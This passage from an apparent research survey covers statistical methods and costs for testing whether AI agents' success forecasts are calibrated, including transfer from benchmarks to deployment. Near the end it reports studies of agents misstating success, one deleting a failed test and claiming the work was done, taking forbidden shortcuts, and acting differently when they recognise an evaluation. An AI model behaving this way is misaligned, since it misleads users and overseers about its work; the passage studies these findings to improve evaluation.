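The signed gap and the Brier score are noisy in small samples, but on average they are right. ECE is different because it takes absolute values. In each bin, the success rate misses the true probability by chance, and misses in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the expected miss in a bin with n runs is about

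0.8 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

The table gives the resulting ECE for a perfect forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| Independent runs | Bins | Expected ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 300 | 5 | 0.04 |
| 300 | 10 | 0.06 |
| 300 | 20 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.03 |

*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) found this bias in simulations with 200 data points and 15 bins, and showed that it is worst for perfectly calibrated models. A very low ECE from a small test can therefore be a warning sign. Kaddour and colleagues reported an ECE of 0.01 on 100 tasks after recalibration. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 0.04 on 100 new tasks with all its forecasts in a single bin, so the low figure probably reflects luck or a recalibration curve fitted to the same tasks it was tested on.

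Using fewer bins reduces the bias but can hide real errors, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, measured an image classifier on 25,000 images, enough to make chance errors small. With 15 bins its calibration error was about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true value was at least twice as high.

The best number of bins grows with the sample size. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) includes a rule that sets the number of bins to the cube root of the sample size, which gives 6 bins for 300 runs and 10 for 1,000. Roelofs and colleagues also found less bias with bins that hold equal numbers of cases than with bins of equal width.

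Language models complicate binning further because they express confidence in few distinct numbers. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), GPT-5.2's confidence on a set of exam questions clustered at values such as 90, 95 and 100, and switching from 10 to 20 bins changed its ECE by up to about 13%. When a model uses only a few values, giving each value its own bin makes more sense.

One can also subtract the expected noise. Kumar and colleagues study an estimator from meteorology that does this for the squared error in each bin:

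(mean forecast − success rate)² − success rate · (1 − success rate) / (n − 1)

If thirty runs have a mean forecast of 0.6 and a success rate of 0.5, the squared gap is 0.0100 and the expected noise is 0.0086, so nearly all of the apparent error could be due to chance. With B bins, the estimator that subtracts this noise needs a sample that grows with √B, compared with B for the usual estimator. However, it assumes that runs are independent. If a bin contains several runs of the same task, the noise is larger than the formula gives and the correction is too small.

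### Comparing with a simulated calibrated forecaster

Another remedy is to keep ECE and estimate the value a calibrated forecaster would have received on the same data. The evaluator keeps the real forecasts but replaces each outcome with a random one, drawn as a success with the stated probability. Repeating this many times gives the range of ECE values that chance alone produces. *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006) introduced a version of this method for weather forecasts.

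One variant, described in *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019), also draws a new sample of forecasts for each simulation. *T-Cal* (2022) shows that the other, which keeps the forecasts fixed, has an exact false-alarm rate. For example, an evaluator who rejects calibration only when the real score is worse than all 19 simulated scores will wrongly reject calibrated forecasts 5% of the time.

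With trajectories, the simulation has to keep each run's steps together or test one step number at a time, because drawing a separate outcome for every step would give one run several outcomes. Repeated runs of a task cause a similar problem. They share the task's difficulty, and if the simulation leaves this out, the simulated outcomes vary too little and the test raises too many false alarms.

Lin and colleagues used such a reference for the ratio of the worst error at any step to the pooled error. In 20,000 simulations of a forecaster calibrated at every step, the median ratio was 2.20, and 95% of the ratios fell between 1.13 and 5.02. The HotpotQA agent's ratio of 2.3 was therefore unremarkable. After recalibration, its ratio was 9.3, far outside that range, so the error that remained at late steps was not just chance.

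### Resampling, refitting and counting comparisons

Most recent studies compute their intervals with a bootstrap. The evaluator samples with replacement from the original dataset to make a new one of the same size, recalculates the measure, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

The evaluator has to resample the largest unit whose parts are related, which is a whole run with all its steps if each task was run once, or a whole task with all its runs if tasks were repeated. Rupawalla drew 20,000 resamples of 25 tasks and always kept a task's eight attempts together. Bouchard and Chauhan also resampled by task for every AUROC they report. To compare two forecasters, the evaluator calculates the difference between their scores within each resample, because the same chance selection of tasks affects both.

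If a forecast depends on a fitted curve, the curve has to be refitted in every resample. Otherwise the interval leaves out how much the curve would vary with different runs. In the HotpotQA data, refitting widened the interval for the recalibrated forecast's ECE from 0.018–0.076 to 0.017–0.133. Without refitting, the step-count baseline was significantly better calibrated than the agent's stated forecasts, but with refitting the interval for the difference included zero.

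A bootstrap resample usually contains some runs more than once, so Lin and colleagues kept all copies of a run in either the fitting data or the test data. The bootstrap doesn't remove the upward bias of ECE, and can add to it, because each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct runs. This added bias may be why the recalibrated forecast's measured ECE of 0.028 is so close to the bottom of its interval.

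Testing many differences raises the chance of a false positive. With twelve independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result is 46%. The Holm correction deals with this by sorting the p-values and comparing the smallest with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on, stopping at the first that fails. Of Lin and colleagues' twelve HotpotQA comparisons with the step-count baseline, five were significant before the correction and two after it, one of which involved the baseline that used the final length of the run. After a similar adjustment over 24 comparisons, Rupawalla found clear support for only three differences between models.

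Counting comparisons can also strengthen a finding. In 21 of Bouchard and Chauhan's 240 cases, the whole interval for a token-probability score was below an AUROC of 0.5. If the scores contained no information, we would expect about six such cases by chance. The 240 cases overlap, so this isn't a formal test, but it suggests that some of the reversed rankings are real.

### What more labelled runs can improve

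Fitting a correction takes much less data than verifying one. Lin and colleagues split their 300 HotpotQA runs at random 400 times. Each time, they used some runs to fit a recalibration curve for the agent's stated forecasts and a regression on the step count, then tested both on other runs. When fitted to 25 labelled runs, both had a lower calibration error than the raw forecasts in about three quarters of the splits. With 200, they almost always did.

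Labels from just 25 runs can help because much of the error comes from forecasts being too high or too low overall. But 25 runs are too few to confirm that the correction worked. At the agent's success rate of 66%, the interval is about ±0.19, and the correction did not help in roughly a quarter of the splits.

Discrimination did not improve with more labels. The step count's AUROC stayed near 0.56 at every sample size, and recalibration at best matched the raw forecasts' ranking. Methods with richer inputs, such as the activation classifiers of Mammen and colleagues, can still learn a better ranking from outcome labels.

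### Why late steps have the fewest data

Fewer runs contribute to later steps because some have already finished. Only 15 of the 300 HotpotQA runs reached step 6, and two of them succeeded, so the true success rate at that step could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 38%. The agent's mean forecast of 45% was too high, but the size of the error is very uncertain.

Combining neighbouring steps helps less than it seems to, because the 99 forecasts from steps 4 to 6 come from the same 55 runs. Reporting the signed gap for such a group, with its number of runs, is still better than leaving the group out.

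The shortage depends on how many steps the tasks take. In ALFWorld, 68% of Qwen's runs reached step 20, so an evaluator can test forecasts at that step with little loss of data. On HotpotQA, only one run in twenty reached step 6, so collecting 500 runs at that step would mean starting about 10,000. Restarting the agent several times from each of the 15 histories that reached step 6 would take less compute. It would measure the chance of success from each history more precisely, but the sample would still contain only 15 histories.

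## The cost of producing trajectories and ways to reduce it

Evaluators pay for the tokens the model reads and writes, the time the environment runs, grading, and any human review of a labelled trajectory. Tokens usually cost the most because the agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step. If each step adds c tokens, a run of T steps reads cT(T + 1)/2 input tokens in total, or 1,275c for 50 steps. Providers charge less for text the model has recently processed. For several models in *TraceBench* (2026), this cached input costs a tenth of the normal price, which would cut the input bill for the 50-step run by more than 85%.

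### What 2,000 runs cost

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is a public project that runs many agents under one setup. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) reports 21,730 runs for about $40,000, an average of $1.84 each. The true average may be lower. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) shows that HAL's cost column counted some model calls twice, which exactly doubled the recorded cost of 70 of the 134 benchmark passes checked.

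More recent figures vary widely. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, cite a leaderboard on which running GPT-5.5 once on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified costs $760. *OSWorld 2.0* lists costs from about $2.40 to $76 per task. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, gave 15 models up to three hours for each of 77 command-line tasks, at an average cost of $48. Their cost estimates ignore discounts for cached input, so they are upper bounds.

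The table shows the cost of a calibration study with 2,000 runs, which is about the number needed to detect a gap of 0.05 with eight attempts per task.

| Benchmark and agent | Cost per run | 2,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.5 | $1.52 | $3,000 |
| HAL, average | $1.84 | $3,700 |
| OSWorld 2.0, MiniMax M3 | $2.40 | $4,800 |
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 | $76 | $152,000 |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, average | $48 | $97,000 |
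| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-6 Astra | $397 | $794,000 |

The expensive benchmarks also have few tasks. With 77 tasks, 2,000 runs would be about 26 attempts per task. If attempts at the same task had a correlation of 0.5, those runs would provide only as much information as about 150 independent runs. Failures also cost more than successes. GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $664 per unsolved task and $101 per solved task, since failing runs tend to last longer and the third hour of a run costs far more than the first.

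The cost of environment time is mostly machine rental. *OSWorld 2.0* pauses for three seconds after every action, which adds 16 minutes to a typical 318-step run by Claude Opus 4.7 and about 530 machine-hours to 2,000 such runs. Hardware costs more when the agent has to train models. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that a one-seed run of MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, costs about $5,500, roughly half of it for graphics processors.

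Grading a run with a program costs almost nothing, but using a model as the judge can cost more than the run itself. In PaperBench, where agents replicate research papers, one attempt costs about $400 in model calls. Grading it costs $66 with a small judge and about $830 with a larger one.

Human review is the most expensive method when people label every step. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) needed more than 5,000 person-hours to label 305 computer-use trajectories for *OSWorld-Pro*, or about 16 hours each. At that rate, 2,000 trajectories would take about 33,000 hours. Their best model judge labelled all 305 for $250 and agreed with people 94% of the time on whether a subgoal had been completed, but it was much worse at recognising impossible subgoals. Outcome labels take less work, though people still disagree about them. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026),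 two to four students judged each of 931 phone-agent runs, and pairs of students agreed 88% of the time.

### The cost of the estimate being tested

Some confidence estimates add almost no computation to a run, while others multiply the amount required. The table lists the model calls and environment steps for a 50-step run, including the run itself, with k = 8 for methods that use repetition.

| Method | Model calls | Environment steps |
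|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 50 | 50 |
| Stated confidence, written with each action | 50, each about a line longer | 50 |
| Eight samples of every action | 400 | 50 |
| Eight complete runs | 400 | 400 |
| Eight continuations from steps 10, 20, 30 and 40 | 850 | 850 |
| Eight continuations from every step | 9,850 | 9,850 |

Having an agent state its confidence adds few tokens only if the model doesn't have to read the history again. Suppose the request and the answer take 75 tokens per step and the history averages 7,500 tokens. Over 50 steps, stating the confidence along with each action adds about 3,800 tokens, while making a separate request at each step, which requires the model to read the history again, adds about 380,000.

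Sampling every action eight times takes as many model calls as eight complete runs but usually costs less, because the eight samples share one history, which the provider can cache, and the environment executes only one of them. *Don't Overthink It* (2026) reduces the number of calls by drawing a few samples first and adding more only when they disagree. That method was designed for choosing actions, and the agreement it measures may not be a calibrated confidence.

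Comparing whole runs multiplies the cost by eight, so the $3,000 study on SWE-bench Verified would cost $24,000. A study that already makes eight attempts per task can avoid the extra cost by scoring each run against the other seven, although it then covers only 250 tasks. The extra runs may not be worth the expense. In *Last Step Matters*, Li and colleagues compared ten measures of agreement across eight runs with the confidence an agent stated at its last step. On both web-search benchmarks, stated confidence had a higher AUROC than all ten agreement measures for both models tested. Agreement did better only on Humanity's Last Exam.

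Continuations give more precise labels but take the most compute. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) calculates that, in mathematical reasoning, the compute needed to continue from every position grows with the square of the length. For a 50-step agent, continuing from every step adds as many steps as 196 full runs. Continuing from only four checkpoints reduces that to 16 runs.

### Runs that nobody can repeat

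All methods that repeat a run assume that the environment can be restored to its earlier state. An agent that has emailed a customer cannot try again from the step before the email, because the customer may have read it. If the agent deleted a file inside a virtual machine, an evaluator can restore a saved copy of the machine, but this doesn't undo changes to outside systems such as a bank, an airline or someone else's inbox. Kapoor and colleagues found agents in their logs that had booked flights with the wrong credit card. Repeating such a run eight times on a real booking site could produce eight charges, whereas resetting a simulation removes the charge.

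Evaluators therefore build environments they can reset. *OSWorld 2.0* replaces email, banking and team chat with websites on its own servers, and a language model plays the user. This makes runs safe to repeat but leaves out much of what other people do. Only 10 of its 108 tasks involve an environment that changes while the agent works, and only six test whether the agent asks the user when it should. A simulated user also introduces errors and uses more tokens.

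Bjarnason and colleagues found that agents can act differently from the same starting point even at temperature zero, so resetting the environment doesn't guarantee the same run. To measure an intervention's effect, an evaluator must therefore compare the resulting run with both the original run and a rerun from the same step without the intervention.

### Reusing runs that already exist

Reusing released trajectories avoids the cost of producing new ones. HAL's logs, Bjarnason and colleagues' 60,000 coding runs, and Lin and colleagues' traces have all been released. Shi and colleagues gathered more than 21,000 trajectories with known outcomes from three benchmarks. These are enough to test a separate forecaster that reads transcripts, but they don't include what the agent would have said if asked during the run. They also cover only the agents that were current when the runs took place.

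Old labels also need checking. Liu found that HAL's general-purpose agent often ended airline conversations in a way that never triggered the grader. Only 51% of its runs had been graded, and HAL stored the rest as failures. On tasks that involve the database, grading the missing runs raised the agent's success rate from 30% to 43%. A forecaster who always predicted 0.43 would have looked overconfident by 0.13 because of this fault alone.

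HAL also recorded the grader's actions as the agent's own in 68% of the airline files, because the benchmark replays the correct actions to compute a grade. A forecaster trained on these files could learn to look for the grader's actions, since a run without them was often ungraded and therefore labelled a failure. HAL's maintainers confirmed both faults and added warnings, but left the archived files unchanged. Liu's corrections needed no new agent runs, so a similar check costs little compared with the runs it saves.

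Reinforcement learning produces even more outcomes. One training run in *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) generated 259,200 trajectories in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone apps, using about 2,690 GPU-hours, or 37 seconds of GPU time per trajectory. But the agent changes with every update, as *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) points out, so pooling the whole log mixes the success rates of many different agents. A single update provides 2,880 runs on 90 tasks, worth about 175 independent runs if the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.5. The agent also probably does better on these training tasks than on new ones. Hathidara trained an agent's forecasts on such outcomes but tested them on new tasks.

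### Branching from a shared history

Branching avoids repeating the steps that several runs share. Eight continuations from step 25 of a 50-step run take 225 steps in total, including the shared 25, compared with 400 for eight full runs. However, all eight continuations have the same history up to step 25, so they don't show how runs vary before that point.

In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) replayed 1,864 recorded agent trajectories up to each step, inserted a piece of advice and let the agent finish, which produced about 82,000 continuations. The paper describes the data as expensive to build. Almost all the continuations contain advice, so they show how much advice helps the agent, and an evaluator can't use them directly as labels for a forecast of what the agent would do alone. Raghu and colleagues' continuations of cut-off HotpotQA runs are closer to what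 a calibration test needs.

### Running fewer tasks or stopping early

Some ways of reducing the number of tasks needed to rank agents are unsuitable for measuring calibration. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, kept only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and mostly preserved the order of the agents, but absolute scores were much harder to predict. This filter also discards the easiest and hardest tasks, where most forecasts near 1 and 0 should occur.

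Shi and colleagues instead cut individual runs short. Their classifiers monitor an agent, stop it once they are confident of the outcome, and record the predicted outcome as the result. On SWE-bench Verified, they stopped about 35% of runs, predicted the outcome correctly in 95% of those, and saved 26% of all steps. Fewer than 2% of all labels would be wrong, but even these few errors can hide overconfidence. A run that looks like a clear success but would later fail exposes an overconfident forecaster, and this method would record it as a success.

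An evaluator can also let every run finish and stop starting new ones once the answer is clear. The stopping rule has to allow for repeated looks at the data. Applying an ordinary 5% test after each of ten equal batches raises the chance of a false alarm to about 19%. A valid alternative treats the test as a series of fair bets against the forecaster:

Wₙ = (1 + λ(c₁ − y₁)) × … × (1 + λ(cₙ − yₙ))

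Here c is the forecast, y is the outcome, and λ is a positive stake small enough to keep every factor above zero. If the forecasts are calibrated given everything seen so far, each factor averages 1, so W does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that W ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20. The evaluator can therefore check W after every run and conclude that the forecasts are too high as soon as it reaches 20.

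Suppose the forecast is always 0.8 and λ is 0.5. Each success multiplies W by 0.9 and each failure by 1.4. If the true success rate is 0.6, the test ends after about 42 runs on average, compared with 500 for a fixed plan designed to find a gap of 0.05. If the true rate is 0.75, the average is nearly 600, so the method saves runs only when the forecasts are badly wrong. The gap measured when the test stops also tends to be exaggerated.

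When an agent attempts the same task repeatedly, each result helps predict the next, which breaks the fair-bet condition, so each run should use a new task. The evaluator must also process the results in the order the runs began, because short runs finish first and in many settings succeed more often. The test comes from general statistics, and nobody appears to have published its use on agents' forecasts.

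### Combining model grades with human ones

Model grades are cheap but often biased. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compared judges with expert labels on 292 web-agent runs, of which 32% had succeeded. When the general-purpose language models judged a run successful, they were right 77% to 89% of the time, but they recognised only 35% to 65% of the real successes, so they underestimated the success rate. Grading more runs with such a judge makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this bias.

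Prediction-powered inference corrects this with a small human sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). Suppose people and the model both grade n randomly chosen runs, and the model alone grades another N. With f for the model's grade and Y for the human one, the estimated success rate is

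(1/N) Σⱼ fⱼ + (1/n) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

The first term is the model's success rate on the runs it graded alone. The second is its average error on the runs that people checked. The squared standard error is about

Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

so the gain depends on how often the model and the people disagree. The table assumes a true success rate of 32%, 200 runs graded by both and 1,800 by the model alone. The strict judge recognises 55% of successes and is right in 85% of the cases it passes.

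| Method | 95% interval | Worth this many human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±0.065 | 200 |
| With the strict judge | ±0.059 | 240 |
| With the strict judge, weighted | ±0.054 | 290 |
| With a judge wrong 5% of the time, equally in both directions | ±0.038 | 590 |

Using the strict judge alone would give an estimated success rate of 21%. The correction removes that bias but adds little precision, so 1,800 extra runs would not be worthwhile if this were their only use. The third row uses PPI++, a refinement that multiplies the model's contribution by a weight chosen from the data, here about 0.6.

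The same correction works for any score that is an average. For the Brier score, the evaluator replaces f with (c − f)² and Y with (c − Y)². The correction can matter even when a judge's errors nearly cancel in the success rate, because those errors still make a good forecaster's Brier score look worse. In *iOSWorld* (2026), for example, a judge of phone-agent runs was too lenient on 79 criteria and too strict on 69.

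The method treats the human labels as correct and requires people to check a random sample. If they check suspicious runs more often, the evaluator has to weight the labels to correct for this. Most applications so far concern language models' answers. For example, *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) estimated how often people prefer one chatbot to another, using a judge that agreed with them in 68% of comparisons. Testing agents' forecasts this way would need few new tools, since several of the benchmarks above already have both model grades and human labels for the same runs.

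## Whether calibration measured on benchmarks holds in deployment

Evaluators test forecasts on benchmark runs to learn how far to trust them on other work, such as the requests a real airline receives. But a calibration result describes only the combination of forecaster, agent and tasks that was tested. If the tasks or the agent change, a forecast of 0.8 may no longer mean an 80% chance of success, even if the forecaster is unchanged.

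### What changes outside the benchmark

| Change | Airline example | Measures it disturbs |
|---|---|---|
| Task mix | More complicated refunds | AUROC and the Brier score's uncertainty term; also ECE if the forecasts don't reflect difficulty |
| Base rate of success | The agent fails more often, but its successes and failures look the same as before | Signed gap, ECE and Brier score, but not AUROC |
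| Tools and users | The live database times out and real customers change their minds | Potentially all of them |
| Model or surrounding software | A new model version or system prompt | Potentially all of them; the ranking can even reverse |
| Definition of success | The airline cares whether the customer calls back, not about the exact database state | Signed gap, ECE and Brier score; also AUROC if the new definition relabels some kinds of run more than others |
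| Step limit | 20 steps instead of 50 | Signed gap, mostly for runs that tend to be long, and any baseline that uses the step count |

An evaluator can study the last two changes using recorded runs, by regrading them under the new definition or applying a shorter limit to them. New tools, users or models require new runs.

### Correcting for a different success rate

Suppose a forecast of 0.8 was calibrated on a benchmark where 60% of runs succeed, and only 30% succeed in deployment. If nothing else about the signal changes, Bayes' rule gives the new probability. It is easiest to write with odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

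new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

Here π is the success rate on the benchmark and π′ is the rate in deployment. The original probability of 0.8 has odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The benchmark and deployment success rates have odds of 1.5 and 0.43, so the new odds are 4 × 0.43/1.5 = 1.14, a probability of about 0.53.

The formula assumes *label shift*, meaning that the proportion of successful runs may change between the benchmark and deployment, but the distribution of forecasts within each group, successful and failed, stays the same. Under this assumption, AUROC doesn't change.

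A lower success rate doesn't always call for the correction. The earlier agent succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and the forecaster predicts 0.9 or 0.1 accordingly. If the share of hard tasks rises from a half to three quarters, the success rate falls from 50% to 30%, but both forecasts are still exactly right. The odds formula would wrongly lower the 0.9 to 0.79.

An operator can't tell from the success rate alone which of these has happened, and has to check some local runs with similar forecasts. In the first example, the operator needs roughly 20 to 30 independent runs with forecasts near 0.8 to find out whether about 80% or about 53% succeed.

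### How the correction worked on unfamiliar agents

Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, tested the correction on 4,989 recorded runs by ten models on SWE-bench Verified. Cao trained one classifier to predict success and another to predict failure, using the actions and feedback in nine models' runs, then applied both to the tenth model's runs. A prediction counted once either classifier reached a confidence of 0.95.

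Predictions of success had an average confidence of 0.966 and were right 94.6% of the time. Predictions of failure averaged 0.961 but were right only 85.4% of the time. Correcting for each model's success rate reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.106 to 0.042 for failure predictions, but only from 0.019 to 0.017 for success predictions.

The improvement for failure predictions came almost entirely from one model. The data record every run by Gemini 3 Pro as a success, which looks more like an error than a real result, so all 25 predictions that the model would fail counted as wrong. Without those 25, the published counts imply a gap of 0.042 before any correction.

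For some models the correction left large errors. When the classifier predicted success for GPT-5-mini, its average confidence was 0.97, but only 78% of the runs succeeded. The correction reduced that gap only from 0.19 to 0.14. Failure predictions for two Claude models were about 0.11 too confident before and after the correction, although these figures come from only 61 and 41 predictions.

Most models did not have this problem. When Cao trained the classifiers on eight models and applied them to the other two, the two models' corrected gaps typically differed by only 0.02 for success predictions and 0.04 for failure predictions. The predictions transferred well to most unfamiliar models but badly to a few, and an operator could not have identified those few without knowing the outcomes. A second test on Terminal-Bench did not settle whether the same errors occur there, because no success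 prediction for GPT-5-mini reached 0.95.

Cao also calculated each model's success rate from the very outcomes being predicted. An operator would have to estimate it, which adds further error.

### Holistic Trajectory Calibration on unseen tasks

Zhang and colleagues ran what is probably the broadest test of a trained estimator on tasks it had not seen. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), summarises a finished run with 48 numbers, nearly all of them based on the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens. Nineteen describe how these probabilities change between steps or from one token to the next, 14 describe the first and last steps, and ten describe how stable the probabilities are. The other five measure length, including the number of steps. A logistic regression turns the numbers into a probability of success:

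c = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

where x holds the 48 features and w their fitted weights. One version keeps all the features. The reduced version, which produced the results below, sets many weights to zero and kept between 5 and 23 features on average, depending on the benchmark.

The eight benchmarks were three sets of factual questions (SimpleQA, HotpotQA and StrategyQA), four sets of harder problems (MATH500, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE), and one set of assistant tasks (GAIA). Most had 500 tasks, but GAIA had 165. The agent answered by writing Python code that could call tools such as a web search. Unlike airline work, none of the benchmarks involves changing a customer's records.

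When Zhang and colleagues trained and tested on the same benchmark, ECE was between 0.03 and 0.14 and AUROC between 0.64 and 0.82. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 when they trained on one benchmark and tested on another.

| Trained on | Tested on | ECE | ECE if trained on the test benchmark | AUROC | AUROC if trained on the test benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
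| SimpleQA | StrategyQA | 0.064 | 0.055 | 0.681 | 0.665 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.689 | 0.665 |
| MMLU-Pro | MATH500 | 0.081 | 0.048 | 0.792 | 0.816 |
| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |
| All except GAIA | GAIA | 0.118 | 0.142 | 0.647 | 0.686 |

Transfer to GPQA made both the probabilities and the ranking worse. On HLE the ranking was as good as with direct training, but the probabilities were useless. Judging from the published scores, the agent solved about 85% of the MMLU-Pro tasks and 10% of the HLE tasks, and the transferred forecasts averaged about 0.6 on HLE. The odds formula would turn a forecast of 0.6 into 0.03, which is too low because the forecasts had already fallen part of the way toward the HLE success rate before any correction.

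Zhang and colleagues also published the results for all 56 pairs of benchmarks. With GPT-4.1, AUROC was above 0.5 in every pair, so some ability to rank runs carried over. Calibration carried over much less reliably, with ECE below 0.10 in only 12 pairs and above 0.20 in 29.

The paper attributes the successful transfers to similar reasoning and answer formats, but similar success rates could explain much of the pattern. All 12 pairs with good transfer are among five benchmarks on which the agent apparently solved 70% to 90% of the tasks, while it solved only about 40% of GPQA and GAIA. The pattern also depended on the model. Transfer from SimpleQA to MATH500 gave an ECE of 0.08 with GPT-4.1 and 0.48 with GPT-4o.

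The result on GAIA is the main evidence for a general-purpose estimator. The estimator had a lower ECE there than direct training did, but its Brier score of 0.245 was worse than direct training's 0.233 and barely better than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 0.5 would get.

HTC needs token probabilities, which some providers don't release, and it scores only finished runs. Zhang and colleagues applied it to several models but did not report training it on one model's runs and testing it on another's.

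### Signals that depend on the model and the task

A new model can change which uncertainty signal is worth using. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the agents' stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.66 on SimpleQA, GPQA and HLE. In *Last Step Matters*, Li and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.85 for confidence stated at the last step of research tasks, which also included HLE questions. The models, tools and wording differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but a developer who had read only the first would be less likely to use stated confidence than one who had read only the second.

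The usefulness of token probabilities also varies. *CURA* (2026) tested how well they separated a small computer-use agent's true claims of completion from its false ones. The best summary of these probabilities had an AUROC of 0.687, lower than those of several signals based only on the agent's actions. When Mammen and colleagues rebuilt HTC for coding tasks, it ranked runs better than their measure of changing activations in four of nine settings and worse in five. On one model's shell commands, its Brier score was 0.221, worse than the 0.211 of a constant forecast, although they had trained it on the same kind of task.

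In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li and colleagues tested P(True), the probability a model gives when asked whether its own output is correct. P(True) predicted failure only weakly for a Gemma model and worse than chance for a Qwen model, with an AUROC of 0.44. Yet for both models it was the most consistent indicator of which steps would benefit from advice.

More capable models may also be harder to predict. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* compared 17 models and found a correlation of −0.66 between a model's capability and how well a predictor could tell its successful attempts at a task from its failed ones. The AUROC for this was 0.83 for the weakest model but only 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. After a model upgrade, a monitor could therefore lose the ability to tell successful attempts at a task from failed ones, even if its overall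 AUROC remains acceptable because it recognises hard tasks.

Calibration may suffer less when the changes to a model are smaller. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) reused a separate confidence model after the language model it was built for had been trained further. The confidence model still improved calibration and ranking at all three stages of one training method. With a second method, which taught the language model to reason about its confidence, the benefit became inconsistent at later stages, probably because the language model's internal representations had shifted further. These tests used single answers, not agent runs.

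A method can work on a new model after retraining, even if the version fitted to the old model doesn't. Hathidara repeated the confidence training on a model twice as large, and pooled AUROC rose from 0.697 to 0.729. This result doesn't show that the old version would have worked without retraining. Good calibration on the original data also doesn't guarantee good calibration on new data. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a variant based on token probabilities was well calibrated on the data it was built for but did worse than the raw probabilities when transferred between sets of maths questions.

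### Studies of live runs

Nobody appears to have published a calibration test of an agent's forecasts on live runs. The closest studies measure behaviour in real use but include no forecasts.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how often six models responded properly to a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task, in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in production. All six did so less often in the evaluations than in comparable production situations. A forecaster calibrated on those evaluations to predict good safety decisions would therefore be underconfident in production. The result is little evidence about whether agents finish ordinary tasks more often in production.

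In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce and found that the agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of them. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that the tests were converted. Anyone who uses the agent's closing message as the outcome would record such a run as a success, and an overconfident forecast would look correct.

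### When a model recognises the test

A benchmark may also fail to represent real use because the model can tell it is being tested. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic reports how often this model recognises tests but says little about how recognition changes its behaviour.

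The evidence on that second point is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling agents they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them what the evaluation measured did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved success rates in opposite directions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempted agents to cheat and added a sentence saying it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then took the forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while its predecessor's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick test on a single task, and peralice calls the result tentative. The added sentence also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's.

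None of these sources measured stated confidence. A model might recognise a test and still report the same probabilities, or it might give more cautious forecasts while performing just as well. Recognition worsens calibration only if it shifts the forecasts and the success rate by different amounts. An evaluator could test this by running the same tasks with and without a sentence telling the model it is being tested, then comparing the signed gap between forecasts and success rate in the two conditions.

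This matters for existing data too. For example, Barkan and colleagues told their coding agents about the evaluation, and nobody knows whether the agents would have given a customer the same confidence estimates.

### Late and missing outcomes

On a benchmark, the grader runs as soon as the agent stops, but an airline that deploys an agent may learn of a mistake only when the passenger reaches the airport. Suppose 70 of 100 runs succeed and customers report half of the 30 failures within a week. If the airline then counts every run without a complaint as a success, it will record a success rate of 85%, and a correct forecast of 0.7 will look 0.15 too low. The simplest remedy is to set a waiting period in advance and score only runs that have passed it. Finding failures that nobody ever reports requires actively checking the runs.

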